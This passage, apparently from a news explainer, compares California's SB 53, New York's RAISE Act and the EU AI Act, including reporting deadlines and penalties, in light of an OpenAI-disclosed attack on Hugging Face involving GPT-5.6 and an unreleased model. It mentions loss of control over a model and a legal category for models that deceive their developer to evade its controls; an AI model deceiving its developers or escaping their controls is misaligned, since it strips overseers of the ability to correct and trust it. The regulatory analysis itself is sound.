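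The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Bonta brought his November case under the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which have no such thresholds.

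In August, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. This requirement would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and a company couldn't weaken it by rewriting its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and keep them secure. It also lets officials act against a dangerous model even if its developer has told the truth about it.

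| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the largest penalty under SB 53. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Engadget reports that the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply to the unreleased model,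 though that argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6.
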